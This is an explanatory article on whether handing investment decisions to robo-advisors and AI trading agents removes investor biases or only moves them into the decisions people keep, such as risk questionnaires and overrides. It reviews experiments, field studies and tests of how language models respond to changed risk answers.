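# Does handing decisions to AI remove human bias or only move it?

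## What is handed over, and what stays with the person?

Delegation means letting another person or a system make a decision on one's behalf. People delegate in medicine, law and office work, but much of the best evidence on how delegation affects human error comes from investing, where account records show what people did and what it cost them. Investors can now delegate to two kinds of software. A robo-advisor turns a client's answers about goals and risk into a portfolio, which it either recommends or runs. An AI agent is an AI system, now usually built on a language model, that acts by itself toward a goal someone gave it. Either one can apply the same rule in a crash as in a boom, which few investors manage. But the investor still makes some decisions, and her bias may move, meaning that a systematic error leaves the decision she delegated and appears in one she kept.

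Suppose Ruth has $100,000 that she used to invest herself. She opens an account with a robo-advisor, answers a page of questions and transfers $85,000. Software now picks the funds and does the trading. Ruth decided to delegate, chose the provider and kept $15,000 back for stocks she likes. Her answers set the goal and the level of risk. In a bad month she may override the system, which means replacing its decision with her own while continuing to use it. She can also close the account at any time.

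### Degrees of delegation

How much of the decision-making Ruth keeps depends on the product. *Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto and Rossi, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts robo-advisors by how closely the advice fits the individual, how involved the client is, how much discretion she has to deviate from the advice, and whether she can talk to a human. Involvement and discretion determine which decisions Ruth keeps, and together they give roughly four levels of control.

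| Degree | What the system does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends a portfolio and leaves the trading to the person | No trade |
| Advice that needs approval | Prepares each trade and waits for a yes | No trade |
| Default execution with a right to override | Trades by itself, but the person can step in and change a decision | The system's choice takes effect |
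| Full delegation | Trades without asking for approval each time; the person sets the goal and can leave | The system's choice takes effect |

Advice alone is the weakest form of delegation. D'Acunto and Rossi report that it often fails because investors have to work out the trades themselves, and many never do. A robo-advisor they studied with Prabhala at an Indian brokerage takes over more of the work. It computes all the trades a client needs, and she places them in a batch with a click. D'Acunto and Rossi propose keeping the term "robo-advising" for this kind of product and calling those that trade by themselves "robo-managers".

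The last two degrees of delegation overlap. Default execution also runs without approval each time, so it is a form of full delegation in which the person can still intervene. In the strictest form, the person cannot replace individual trades and can only restate the goal or leave the service. When D'Acunto and Rossi wrote, the US firms Wealthfront and Betterment gave clients little discretion to intervene, while clients of Vanguard's hybrid service could discuss their wishes with a human adviser who had the power to change the algorithm's allocation.

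Approving a trade beforehand and overriding it afterwards are different powers, even if both count as "staying in control". In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a financial trade as an example of a task whose effects nobody can undo, and argue that such tasks need tighter controls than tasks like drafting an email. Ruth can reverse her robo-advisor's sale only by buying again at the current price.

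### How a robo-advisor works

A robo-advisor starts with a questionnaire. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported that most of the 16 US robo-advisors the research firm Morningstar evaluated for its first report on the industry began with the client's goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. Some providers also ask about income or job security. The target-date fund, the simplest ancestor of these products, uses only the year the client plans to retire.

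The software then converts the answers into a risk score. Most providers sort clients into a few groups, and D'Acunto and Rossi point out that everyone in a group gets the same plan, even if their circumstances differ in other ways, such as having a child about to start college.

The score stands in for a quantity that economists call risk aversion: how much expected return a person will give up to avoid uncertainty. In the models it is a number, written γ (gamma). Many robo-advisors build on Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method, which weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance. With one safe asset and one stock fund, the method gives a simple rule for the share of wealth to put in stocks:

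w = μ / (γσ²)

Here μ is the expected return on stocks above the safe rate, and σ is the standard deviation of that return. If μ is 5% and σ is 18%, a client with a gamma of 3 gets 51% in stocks, and a client with a gamma of 6 gets 26%. So if Ruth's answers make her look twice as risk-averse as she is, she holds half the stocks she should, and the later steps won't correct this, however well they are done.

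For the portfolio, the typical provider offers low-cost index-tracking funds at several levels of risk, according to Morningstar's *Robo-Advisor Report* (2025), though many also sell active strategies. Some products state the goal differently. Scalable Capital, a German firm that D'Acunto and Rossi describe, has the client choose the largest yearly loss she will accept, at a confidence level that is usually 95%, and then adjusts the holdings to stay within it. At that level, a client who picks 15% should expect to lose more than that in about one year out of twenty. She can change the figure later, including when the market is falling.

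The last step, rebalancing, repeats for as long as Ruth stays. It means trading to bring a portfolio back to its intended mix after prices move. Say Ruth's $85,000 starts at its intended mix of 60% stocks ($51,000) and 40% bonds ($34,000). If stocks rise by 20% and bonds stay flat, stocks make up about 64% of the account, so the software sells roughly $4,100 of stocks and buys bonds. After a crash, it sells bonds and buys stocks, when most people would rather not. Long-term robo-advisors usually rebalance every quarter and do not try to predict where the market is heading.

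### What an AI agent adds

A robo-advisor gives its client a short menu, while an agent that runs on a language model takes instructions in ordinary sentences and can be given almost any goal a person can type. Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with small investors, launched agentic trading in May 2026. Customers could tell an agent to build a diversified portfolio from scratch or to shift its concentrations as opportunities arose (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). A simpler version followed in September. It handles requests ranging from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to standing orders called Loops, which check the market on a schedule and trade when certain conditions are met (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

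This moves much of the work back to the customer. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, treat robo-advisors as forerunners of today's agents and observe that any such system needs infrastructure, data and an objective, and that people contest all three because someone has to choose them. With a standard robo-advisor, the provider makes nearly all of those choices and the client answers a few questions about risk. A Robinhood customer picks the language model, writes the objective, decides how much money to put in the agent's separate account, and may cap the size of its trades. Nothing in that arrangement filters out a bad objective. "Sell anything that drops 10%" is a legitimate instruction, and an agent that follows it will sell in every panic, faster than the customer could by hand.

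The customer also decides how much to delegate. By default, the customer must approve each trade, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a product page. Customers can tell the agent to trade without asking, but they remain responsible for the results. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* states that "all investment decisions are yours." Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of both authority and responsibility, whereas Robinhood's terms transfer only authority.

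The customer can also still stop the agent, at least in principle, but this helps only if they are watching. Robinhood (2026) advertised that customers can disable an agent instantly, and Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported that they get an alert whenever it trades. Yet Robinhood's product page also warns that agents' strategies may "move quickly, and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

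Robo-advisors probably manage far more money than agents do. The research firm Cerulli estimates that they held between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024, which Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* calls a "sliver" of the asset-management industry. Some have grown quickly since, including Wealthfront, which reported $51.7 billion in investment advisory assets at the end of April 2026, up 39% in a year, and about 1.46 million funded clients. Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets*, from September, puts the firm's total above $100 billion when cash accounts are included. Agents are newer and have spread fast. Robinhood opened them to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September 2026. By then, more than 150,000 customers, or about one in 200, had opened accounts with the earlier, more technical version, and agents were making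 nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, Roberts reports. That is about 200 per account per day, which is startling if the count includes only completed trades, though it may not. The brokerages eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

### The errors at stake

Five habits account for most of the bias investors might hope to lose by delegating. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained more readily than those that have lost. It costs money in a taxable account because selling at a gain brings a tax bill, which selling at a loss can reduce. Another is trend chasing, or buying whatever has risen lately and expecting it to keep rising. A third is inertia, or leaving things as they are when a change would pay, such as holding savings in cash for years.

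Overconfidence is an inflated view of one's own knowledge or skill. Overconfident investors usually trade too much and hold too few investments, although ignorance can also lead people to hold too few. D'Acunto and Rossi cite brokerage records in which the median US client held three stocks from 1991 to 1996 and four from 2013 to 2015. Panic selling is selling out of fear after prices fall sharply. The seller takes the loss and often misses the recovery too if she waits to feel safe before buying again.

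Delegation affects these biases unevenly. Inertia hurts an investor who must approve each trade, but it can help her under default execution, where doing nothing leaves the plan running. The disposition effect is easy to mismeasure, because a robo-advisor that rebalances also sells winners. It sells them because they have outgrown their share of the portfolio, regardless of what the client paid, so a raw count of winners sold would show a bias where there is none.

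### Telling removal from movement

A fair test starts by comparing a person's total loss from mistakes with and without delegation. Economists can measure that loss with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a person would value as much as a given gamble or portfolio. The loss is the certainty equivalent of the best portfolio available to her minus that of the portfolio she ends up with, after fees.

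In an example with invented numbers, Ruth lost the equivalent of $2,000 a year to mistakes when she invested by herself. With the robo-advisor she loses $900, so delegation has removed $1,100 of loss on balance. Of the remaining $900, $300 is fees and the system's own errors, $400 comes from answers that made her look too cautious, and $200 comes from a withdrawal during a market fall. To show that bias has moved, a researcher has to see an error shrink in the delegated decision and grow in a decision that the person still makes. If Ruth also lost $400 a year by holding too few stocks when she invested alone, her caution has persisted rather than moved. The withdrawal is a better candidate for moved bias, provided that she used to sell single stocks in a panic and has now stopped.

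This is hard to do with real data. People who sign up for a robo-advisor differ from people who do not, and markets change in the meantime, so a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. In the Indian study, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi dealt with this by comparing the change among adopters with the change in a comparison group. A study that covers only the delegated account will also miss the $15,000 in Ruth's other account, where she can keep picking stocks as badly as before. The certainty equivalent also depends on her true risk aversion, and the main evidence for that is often the questionnaire whose accuracy is in doubt. Trading errors such as the disposition effect can be measured from the records without assuming anything about her risk aversion, which is one reason the evidence on them is stronger than the evidence on goals.

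The case that delegation removes bias is straightforward. Most investing errors are prompted by something, such as a falling price on the screen or a stock that doubled a friend's money. Delegation removes nearly all of these prompts and leaves a few decisions that a person can make calmly and in advance. Software also brings fewer biases of its own than a human adviser. D'Acunto and Rossi cite evidence that advisers make the same mistakes in their own accounts as in their clients', whereas an algorithm should leave little room for biases as long as its developers did not build them in.

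The argument that bias only moves is that the person has not changed. Ruth still fears losses when a program holds her funds. She can lower her risk level, override a purchase or withdraw, and a fully automated service has no adviser to talk her out of it. She may drop a good system after one visible error (algorithm aversion), or accept a poor one's output without adequate checking (automation bias). She also keeps the larger decisions. A badly timed sale of one stock costs her once, while a wrong answer about risk distorts every trade the system makes for years, and D'Acunto and Rossi doubt that people with little financial knowledge can state their preferences consistently.

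Both views predict that trading losses will fall, but they differ on what else account records will show. If delegation removes the bias, the decisions clients still make will look no worse than before, even in a crash. If it moves the bias, changes of risk level and withdrawals will cluster after market falls, among the same people who used to sell in a panic.

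## Do investors make fewer mistakes when software carries out the decisions?

Investors do make fewer mistakes when software carries out the decisions, and the best evidence comes from an experiment. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) gave 742 people in the UK £50 each to invest over ten weeks, some with the help of software and some without. The researchers set the odds on every asset and had measured each person's attitude to risk beforehand, so they could calculate how far each portfolio fell short of the best one for that person. This is very hard to do with a real brokerage account. The experiment ran from May to July 2022 and used software that applied a fixed formula, so it tests robo-advice and not AI agents.

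### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and assigned each to one of three groups. The control group invested alone and never heard about any software. The advice group saw a recommended portfolio every week but had to make the trades themselves. In the default-execution group, the software put the recommended portfolio in place each week unless the person overrode it. About 80% of each group signed up for the ten weeks, so the promise of help did not attract more people. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants what their portfolios were worth.

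The market had four assets and three equally likely states of the world, with a new draw every week. This is what £100 in each asset turned into:

| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90 | £90 | £90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £280 | £10 | £10 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £10 | £280 | £10 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £120 | £120 | £36 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A stands in for cash that loses value to inflation. B and C are gambles that break even on average. They pay off in different states, so an investor who splits her money equally between them gets £145 in two states out of three, while B alone pays off in only one. D beats any other single asset in two states out of three, but a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C pays £123, £123 and £42 in the three states, more than D in each. Economists call such an asset dominated, and nobody should hold it, whatever their tolerance for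 risk.

To work out what each person should hold, the researchers needed a figure for gamma. Each participant chose one of five lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes, and played it for real money at 800 points to the pound. The choice fixed the person's gamma, and gamma fixed the portfolio:

| Prizes in the chosen lottery | Gamma | Best share in A, weeks 1–3 | Best share in A, weeks 4–10 |
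|---|---|---|---|
| 760 or 760 points | 3 | 98% | 93% |
| 640 or 900 | 2 | 97% | 89% |
| 560 or 1,040 | 0.8 | 92% | 76% |
| 320 or 1,440 | 0.2 | 66% | 19% |
| 40 or 1,660 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The shares follow from a standard assumption about how people value wealth w, namely that its utility is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ). For an investor like that, the best split in any week depends neither on how much money she has left nor on how many weeks remain, so the ten-week problem breaks down into ten one-week problems. She should never hold D, and if she is averse to risk she should hold B and C in equal amounts. That leaves one choice, the fraction f to put in the risky mix, with the rest in A. Let p be the chance that the mix does badly, r₁ and r₂ its returns in the bad and good cases, and s the return on A. Then

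k = [p(s − r₁) / ((1 − p)(r₂ − s))]^(1/γ)

f = (1 − k)(1 + s) / (s − ks − r₁ + kr₂)

with f capped at 1. Here k is the ratio of her wealth after a bad week to her wealth after a good one, and a cautious investor wants it close to 1. From week 4 on, p is 1/3, r₁ is −90%, r₂ is +45% and s is −10%. With a gamma of 3, k comes to 0.90 and f to 0.07, so 93% stays in A.

The researchers calculated the loss by computing the certainty equivalent of £1 in the portfolio the person chose each week and multiplying the ten weekly figures together. They did the same for the best portfolio, took the difference and multiplied it by £50. The result is how much the person's choices cost her in pounds, leaving luck aside.

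### What the software was worth

| | Control | Advice | Default execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Held B and C in balance | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in the dominated asset, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Investors entirely in A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

Knowing what to do reduced the average investor's loss by £4.63, and having the decisions carried out for her by default reduced it by another £2.82. Sampling error can't explain gaps of this size, since the 95% confidence interval for the loss was £9.19 to £10.81 in the control group and £2.00 to £3.10 in the default-execution group. The averages exclude 11 people who went bankrupt, only two of whom were in the default-execution group.

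Default execution improved on advice more for some mistakes than for others. Avoiding D takes one piece of knowledge, and the advice group held almost as little D as the default-execution group. Rebalancing has to be done every week. Lambrecht and colleagues counted a rebalancing decision as correct when the investor moved to a portfolio with a higher certainty equivalent than the one she would otherwise have drifted into. The advice group did this only 40% of the time, even though the correct answer was on the screen. Each adjustment gained little, and the researchers suspect that many people didn't bother. Under default execution, not bothering did no harm because the software rebalanced for them.

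The cash figures look the most dramatic but are the least useful for judging mistakes. The software never recommended holding only A, so anyone who left it alone counted as still invested, even with 93% of the account in A. Moving entirely into cash also isn't always much of a mistake. On the experiment's payoffs, an investor with a gamma of 3 who held only A for all ten weeks gave up only a little over 50 pence. One with a gamma of 0.2 gave up about £8, and one who didn't mind risk at all gave up more than £30. The row in the table therefore measures who stayed in the market, which matters to Lambrecht and colleagues because European households keep so much of their wealth in cash.

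### Where the remaining loss came from

An investor who accepted the software's portfolio every week would have a loss of zero, because loss is measured against that portfolio. The £2.55 loss that remained under default execution therefore came entirely from overrides. Investors in that group switched to a worse portfolio in about 10% of weeks.

Some of them disagreed with the software. One wrote to the researchers that D was clearly the most attractive asset and added, "I'll be overruling the bot from now on unless it changes its tune." People in the default-execution group also looked at their accounts more than anyone else. In the last week, 56% of them opened the platform, compared with 42% of the advice group and 36% of the control group. About two-thirds of those visitors only checked or confirmed their portfolio, and the other third came to change it.

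Lambrecht and colleagues then examined when people departed from the recommended portfolio. They measured the distance from it by squaring the difference between the actual and recommended share of each of the four assets and adding up the results. Moving 16% of an account from one recommended asset to another gives a distance of 0.05. In the default-execution group, the average distance among people who logged in was about 0.09. The distance in this group grew by 0.05 after a week in which state 3 occurred and every risky asset lost money, and by 0.07 in weeks when D was on offer. In the advice group, it grew by 0.01 after a bad week, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

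If bias had moved, we would expect to see this pattern, in which the software holds steady after a loss and the person reacts in the only way she still can, by overriding it. But the evidence is thin. The analysis was exploratory and covered only the two groups with software, so it can't show whether the same people would have reacted more strongly on their own. Lambrecht and colleagues also could not establish that regret was the motive, since they never saw what each investor would have chosen without the software. A £50 account that pays out for 100 people in 742 is also a milder test than a real bear market. Overrides cost the default-execution group £2.55 each, but its members still lost £7.45 less than people who invested alone.

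### What the benchmark leaves out

The calculation assumes that each person's lottery choice reflects their true risk aversion. If someone chose the wrong lottery, the software built the wrong portfolio and the loss measure missed the error. A participant whose true gamma is 0.2 might pick the safest lottery because the stakes were around a pound and she wasn't paying much attention. The software would then treat her gamma as 3 and keep at least 93% of her money in A. If she followed it exactly for ten weeks, she would give up about £7 judged by her true gamma, nearly as much as default execution saved the average investor, but her measured loss would be zero.

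The researchers would also score an improvement as a mistake if an investor noticed that the portfolio was too cautious and overrode it. Some of the £2.55 may come from such cases, but there is no way to tell how much. The lottery menu is also coarse. The gamma values are rounded midpoints of the range that would explain each choice. The two ranges at the ends have no outer limit, and Lambrecht and colleagues call the values they chose for them somewhat arbitrary. They also admit to a typo in the first lottery, which they say barely changes the best portfolios.

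The experiment shows that software carries out a given goal far better than people do, but it does not test whether the goal is right. Its market had no fees, trading costs or wide choice of assets, and Lambrecht and colleagues present the results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their size.

### Advice that people have to ask for

The advice group in that experiment got a recommendation every week whether they wanted one or not. Many real systems give advice only when asked, so the person still decides whether to seek it. In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors*, Back, Morana and Spann (2023) studied advice on request in two experiments on the disposition effect.

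In the first experiment, held in a German laboratory in December 2019, 195 participants traded six assets over ten rounds. In each round, each asset's price either rose by 6% or fell by 5%, with fixed odds that the participants could not see. An asset that had risen was therefore more likely to have good odds, and the way to make money was to hold the asset with the highest price and sell the losers. Half the participants could ask a chatbot, which gave that advice.

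Back and colleagues measured the disposition effect as the share of available gains that a person sold minus the share of available losses that they sold. Participants without the chatbot sold 20% of their gains and 14% of their losses, for a score of 0.06. Those with the chatbot sold 16% and 23%, for a score of −0.07, and improved mainly by selling more of their losses. An investor who maximized profit would have scored −0.45 on average, so access to correct advice closed only about a quarter of the gap. Twenty of the 96 people with the chatbot never asked it for advice.

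In the second experiment, in June 2021, people asked for advice less often when the advisor was humanlike. One version had a name (Charles), a picture and natural conversation, and the other was a plain button, but both gave the same advice. People asked Charles 3.1 times on average and pressed the button 5.5 times, and about 30% never asked Charles, compared with 12.5% who never pressed the button. The design had only a small, marginally significant effect on selling. When the software gave its advice automatically at the start of every round, the two designs produced about the same disposition effect. Back and colleagues think people asked Charles less because asking something humanlike for help makes them feel less independent.

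### Evidence from real accounts

Field studies observe people investing their own money in real markets rather than simplified experimental ones, but they lack random assignment. Three of the main studies use data from 2014 to 2017 and differ in how much of the decision-making investors delegate to software.

Investors delegate least with the Indian brokerage tool, since they still approve the trades. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) compared clients' trading before and after they first used the tool, with records from April 2015 to January 2017. The disposition effect, on the same kind of measure as in the laboratory, fell by 0.6 percentage points from about 2, or roughly 30%. The paper also examined the rank effect, the tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio and ignore those in the middle. Clients sold 22% of their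 best performers before using the tool, and that share fell by 5.7 points afterward. Their tendency to sell the worst performers was already weak and did not change.

Trend chasing also fell, but this result means little. Before using the tool, clients bought stocks that had risen on an average of 2.45 of the previous five days, which is no more than chance would produce. Afterwards the average fell by 0.03.

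The biases shrank, but none disappeared. Clients who had held one or two stocks before using the tool roughly doubled the number they held, reduced their volatility and earned better returns. Clients who already held more than ten stocks traded more, paid more in fees and did no better. D'Acunto and colleagues could not tell whether the biases shrank because clients learned or because the records now included the tool's unbiased trades. The median user ran the tool only once, so its trades probably don't explain the whole reduction.

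Selection is the bigger worry. Adopters placed 186 trades on average over the period, against 122 for other clients, and logged in about 50% more often. Someone who has just decided to take investing seriously might adopt the tool and trade better for the same reason. To address this, the researchers looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients the advisers called the same day but couldn't reach. All three biases still fell more among the clients who used the tool, although the reduction in portfolio risk disappeared. This comparison helps, but it doesn't rule out selection, because everyone in the first group was willing to try the tool, while the second includes people who would have said no.

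Vanguard's hybrid service trades automatically once the client has accepted a plan. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments and signed up between 2015 and 2017. These clients were well off, with a median of about $408,000 at the firm. After they joined, the share of their wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, the share in international funds rose from 11% to 31%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%. Their Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the safe rate per unit of volatility, improved by 16%. The improvement came from lower risk, since expected returns fell slightly.

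The Sharpe ratio doesn't change when an investor moves money between a risky portfolio and cash, so the gain doesn't depend on whether clients described their risk tolerance correctly. The gain means that clients now held a better mix of assets, but it doesn't show whether they held the right amount of that mix.

The average expense ratio of the clients' funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10% a year, but the service charged up to 0.30% on top, so a typical client's total cost rose. Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients also saved six hours a year, worth about $450. They describe their results as "descriptive rather than causal" because people chose to sign up, but they point out that the algorithm changed the portfolios mechanically, so it is hard to attribute the new holdings to clients changing their own behavior. The data also don't show when clients had a human adviser change their positions.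 This gap matters more for judging whether bias moved, although Rossi and Utkus had heard that such changes were rare.

Wealthfront, which offered no human adviser, came closest to full delegation. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) studies the firm's sudden cut in its minimum account from $5,000 to $500 in July 2015. The share of clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution, people with roughly $1,000 to $42,000 in liquid assets, about doubled, though the poorest fifth still stayed away. Sign-ups did not jump in the same way among wealthier people, who could already afford the old minimum, so the cut itself probably brought in the new clients.

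Reher and Sokolinski compared 1,913 portfolios that people managed themselves with the ones Wealthfront would have given the same people. Wealthfront's portfolios had expected returns about 2 percentage points higher and much less of the risk that comes from holding too few investments. In a model of lifetime saving based on these differences, access to Wealthfront made new clients better off by the equivalent of 0.8% more consumption throughout their lives. The gain was 1.7% for those over 55 and 0.6% for those under 35. Without the better diversification, the gain would have been about 70% smaller.

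That 0.8% is an estimate of what the product can do for someone who uses it well. The expected returns come from a model of market risks fitted to data from 1960 to 2017, not from what clients earned, and the people in the model plan their saving rationally and never sell in a panic. A client who did would benefit less than the model predicts, and Reher and Sokolinski did not set out to measure how many clients do this.

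More recent field evidence supports the same conclusion. Lambrecht and colleagues describe a study by Bianchi and Brière (2026) of a large French employee savings plan, in which people who took up a robo-advisor rebalanced more and earned higher returns. Bianchi and Brière compared them with "robo-curious" employees, who had shown interest in the service but never signed up. This comparison addresses part of the selection problem, though interested people who don't join may still differ from those who do.

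### When the software does only part of the job

Most of these studies looked for errors in decisions that the software had made or recommended. *Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2012) examined a decision that stayed entirely with the person. It studied the sunk cost effect, the tendency to carry on with something because one has already put money, time or effort into it, even if stopping would now be better. The study used records of 6,995 auctions on a German website between August 2009 and May 2010.

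In these auctions, each bid cost a non-refundable €0.50, raised the price by about a cent and added a few seconds to the clock. The last person to bid won. In most auctions, the losers could then buy the item at a posted price minus the fees they had spent. Even after this discount, the item often cost more than in other shops, which made buying it a mistake. The researchers counted a purchase as irrational if the loser paid more, after the discount, than the website itself paid another retailer for the item.

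Bidders could place bids themselves or use a simple program that needed only a number of bids and a price range. Each bid cost the same either way, so the program could not reduce the money sunk in the auction, but it could reduce the time, effort and excitement. Each extra bid raised the odds of an irrational purchase by about 10% among people who bid by hand and about 5% among those who used the program.

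The gap between bidding by hand and using the program grows quickly with the number of bids. For someone who placed 67 bids by hand, the odds of making the bad purchase were 533 times higher than for someone who had placed none. With the program, they were 62 times higher. The increase was still large because the program's users had also spent the money and still had to decide whether to buy. Up to 21 bids, they were slightly more likely than people bidding by hand to make the bad purchase, possibly because setting up the program was itself an investment, though such purchases were very rare at that level.

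Here, people who let a program bid for them showed less bias in their purchase decisions, which they still made themselves. This is the opposite of delegation moving bias from one decision to another. The evidence is narrow because the main estimate rests on 230 people and 240 irrational purchases, and everyone in that group had made at least one such purchase. Bidders also chose when to use the program. Herrmann and colleagues found the same result when they compared each person's behavior across auctions and when they matched program users with similar manual bidders. Neither check rules out that people used the program when they cared less about winning.

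## How do biases get into the goals people set?

The software in the UK experiment inferred each person's attitude to risk from a single lottery choice. Commercial robo-advisors rely on a questionnaire instead, which gives fear, overconfidence and carelessness more chances to affect the answers.

### From answers to a risk score

Few firms disclose how they turn answers into a score. The US brokerage Charles Schwab is one of the very few that publish the exact method, according to Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*. The 2021 edition of Schwab's *Investor profile questionnaire* has seven questions. Two cover when the client will start withdrawing the money and how quickly she will spend it, and they produce a time-horizon score of up to 18. The other five produce a risk score:

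| Question | Lowest-scoring answer | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of investments | None: 1 point | Extensive: 10 |
| Willingness to take risk | Below average: 0 | Above average: 8 |
| Investments owned, now or before | Bonds: 3 | International funds: 8 |
| Reaction if stocks fell 25% in three months | Sell everything: 0 | Buy more: 8 |
| Most acceptable range of yearly returns | −5.1% to +10.8%: 0 | −25.8% to +42.5%: 10 |

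Schwab looks up the two scores on a chart that assigns the client one of five profiles, from conservative to aggressive. The matching portfolios hold 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% in stocks.

Suppose Ruth has the longest possible time horizon. She calls her knowledge "good" (7 points), would take average risks (4), has owned stock funds (6), would do nothing after a 25% fall (5) and picks the second-safest range of returns (3). Her score is 25, but it would be 20 if she admitted that she would sell everything after the fall. When Cho and colleagues gave the questionnaire to language models, scores near 25 at a long horizon came out as "moderately aggressive" and scores near 20 as "moderate". So this one answer determines whether Ruth holds about 80% or 60% in stocks.

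Overconfidence can raise a client's score directly. Claiming "extensive" knowledge instead of "limited" adds seven points, more than the difference between answering that she would sell everything in a crash and that she would do nothing. The question about the 25% fall also requires the client to predict her own behavior. *Robo-advising: Learning Investors' Risk Preferences via Portfolio Choices* (2019) cites research showing that people tend to accept more risk in hypothetical situations than in real ones. A client who answers in a calm year may not learn that she was wrong until a crash.

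Some questionnaires are designed to catch such errors. Schwab has a longer one, with up to 14 questions, for a robo-advisor that financial advisers offer to their clients. Five questions measure how much risk the client's finances and goals allow, and five measure how much she is willing to take. Each set yields a score out of 100, and the two scores count equally. The software flags inconsistent answers so that the adviser can discuss them with her. But a client whose answers are consistently too cautious or too bold would pass this check.

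### How steady the answers are

People often answer the same risk question differently the next time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked the same households one question about financial risk, with four possible answers, in 2007 and 2009. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. In a Swiss and German study that used a 0–10 scale, 36% of 171 people changed their answer by at least two points after only six months.

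The evidence that these shifts follow the market is weaker. The average answer barely changed between the 2007 and 2009 interviews, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale, even though the financial crisis came between them. People moved in both directions, and their changes nearly canceled out. Other surveys and experiments have found that risk aversion rises in bad times, but none of them directly compares robo-advisors' questionnaire scores with recent returns. In a blog post from about 2014, Wealthfront likened some clients' risk-score changes to a chart of market timing, but said that only a very small subset of clients behaved this way.

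When people's answers about risk change, for whatever reason, the AI's advice changes too. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models the profiles of 800 of the US households and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They then changed only the risk answer, replacing the person's 2007 answer with their 2009 one. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The changes were about twice as large for clients under 40 as for those over 60, partly because younger clients changed their answers more often and partly because the models capped older clients' stocks.

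Some of this movement is justified, since a changed answer may reflect a real change of mind. Statisticians have a standard way to decide how far to trust a noisy answer. Let ρ be the answer's reliability, which Bakshi and colleagues take to be the correlation between the two answers, and let R² be the share of the variation in answers that age, income and other known facts predict. The weight to put on the part of the answer that the facts don't predict is

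λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is 0.33, so a one-step change in the answer should change the estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a step. The models' advice swung 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this rule allows. These multiples are correct only if every change between the two interviews was noise, and they shrink if some people really became more or less cautious during the crisis. If the true reliability were 0.8, higher than for any single question Bakshi and colleagues know of, six of the seven models would still overreact, by 30% to 50%.

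The obvious remedy is to trust the answer less, which helps clients who ticked the wrong box but overrules those who meant what they said. One answer isn't enough to tell these clients apart. When the researchers told the models that people often change their answers, most models' advice became steadier, but the models also moved every client toward a middling portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no risk at all went from 4% in stocks to 22%.

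Asking the client about her changed answer worked much better. The researchers scripted clients whose new answer was one step away from their old one. When the models advised at once, the stock share moved by 33.5 points on average. When they asked first and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, it moved by only 1.9 points. When she said the change was deliberate, the models followed it fully. Real clients will be vaguer than scripted ones, and asking can't catch a bias the client sincerely holds, because a frightened client may well confirm that she wants less risk.

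### Learning from choices

Another approach is to infer the client's attitude from what she does. *Learning Investors' Risk Preferences* proposes a robo-advisor that occasionally lets the client pick a portfolio and updates its estimate of her risk aversion from the choice. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) has clients choose between pairs of gambles and fits a curve to their answers. In a trial with 60 people, some gave contradictory answers, which makes it hard to find any curve that fits. *Measuring Financial Advice* (2021) measures the gap between the risk clients state in a questionnaire and the risk their portfolios reveal.

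Choices have the advantage of being real, but they carry the same biases. A system that used Ruth's selling after a crash to estimate her risk tolerance would rate her as very averse to risk and cut her stocks accordingly, treating her panic as a preference. To avoid this, the system needs a way to separate a lasting attitude from a passing mood.

### How often to ask

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which a robo-advisor's client has a true risk aversion that changes over time. It rises with age and in recessions, and it sometimes jumps for personal reasons, such as a change in income. The robo-advisor can observe the date and the state of the economy, but it gets information about the personal changes only when the client reports her risk aversion.

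Her report is biased. After good months she feels bolder than she is, and after bad months more timid. In the model,

reported γ = true γ × exp(−β × average surprise)

The surprise is a month's market return minus the return investors should have expected, averaged over the months since the client's last report. β (beta) measures how strongly recent returns sway her. A client with a β of zero reports accurately. Otherwise, the robo-advisor acts on a distorted figure until she reports again.

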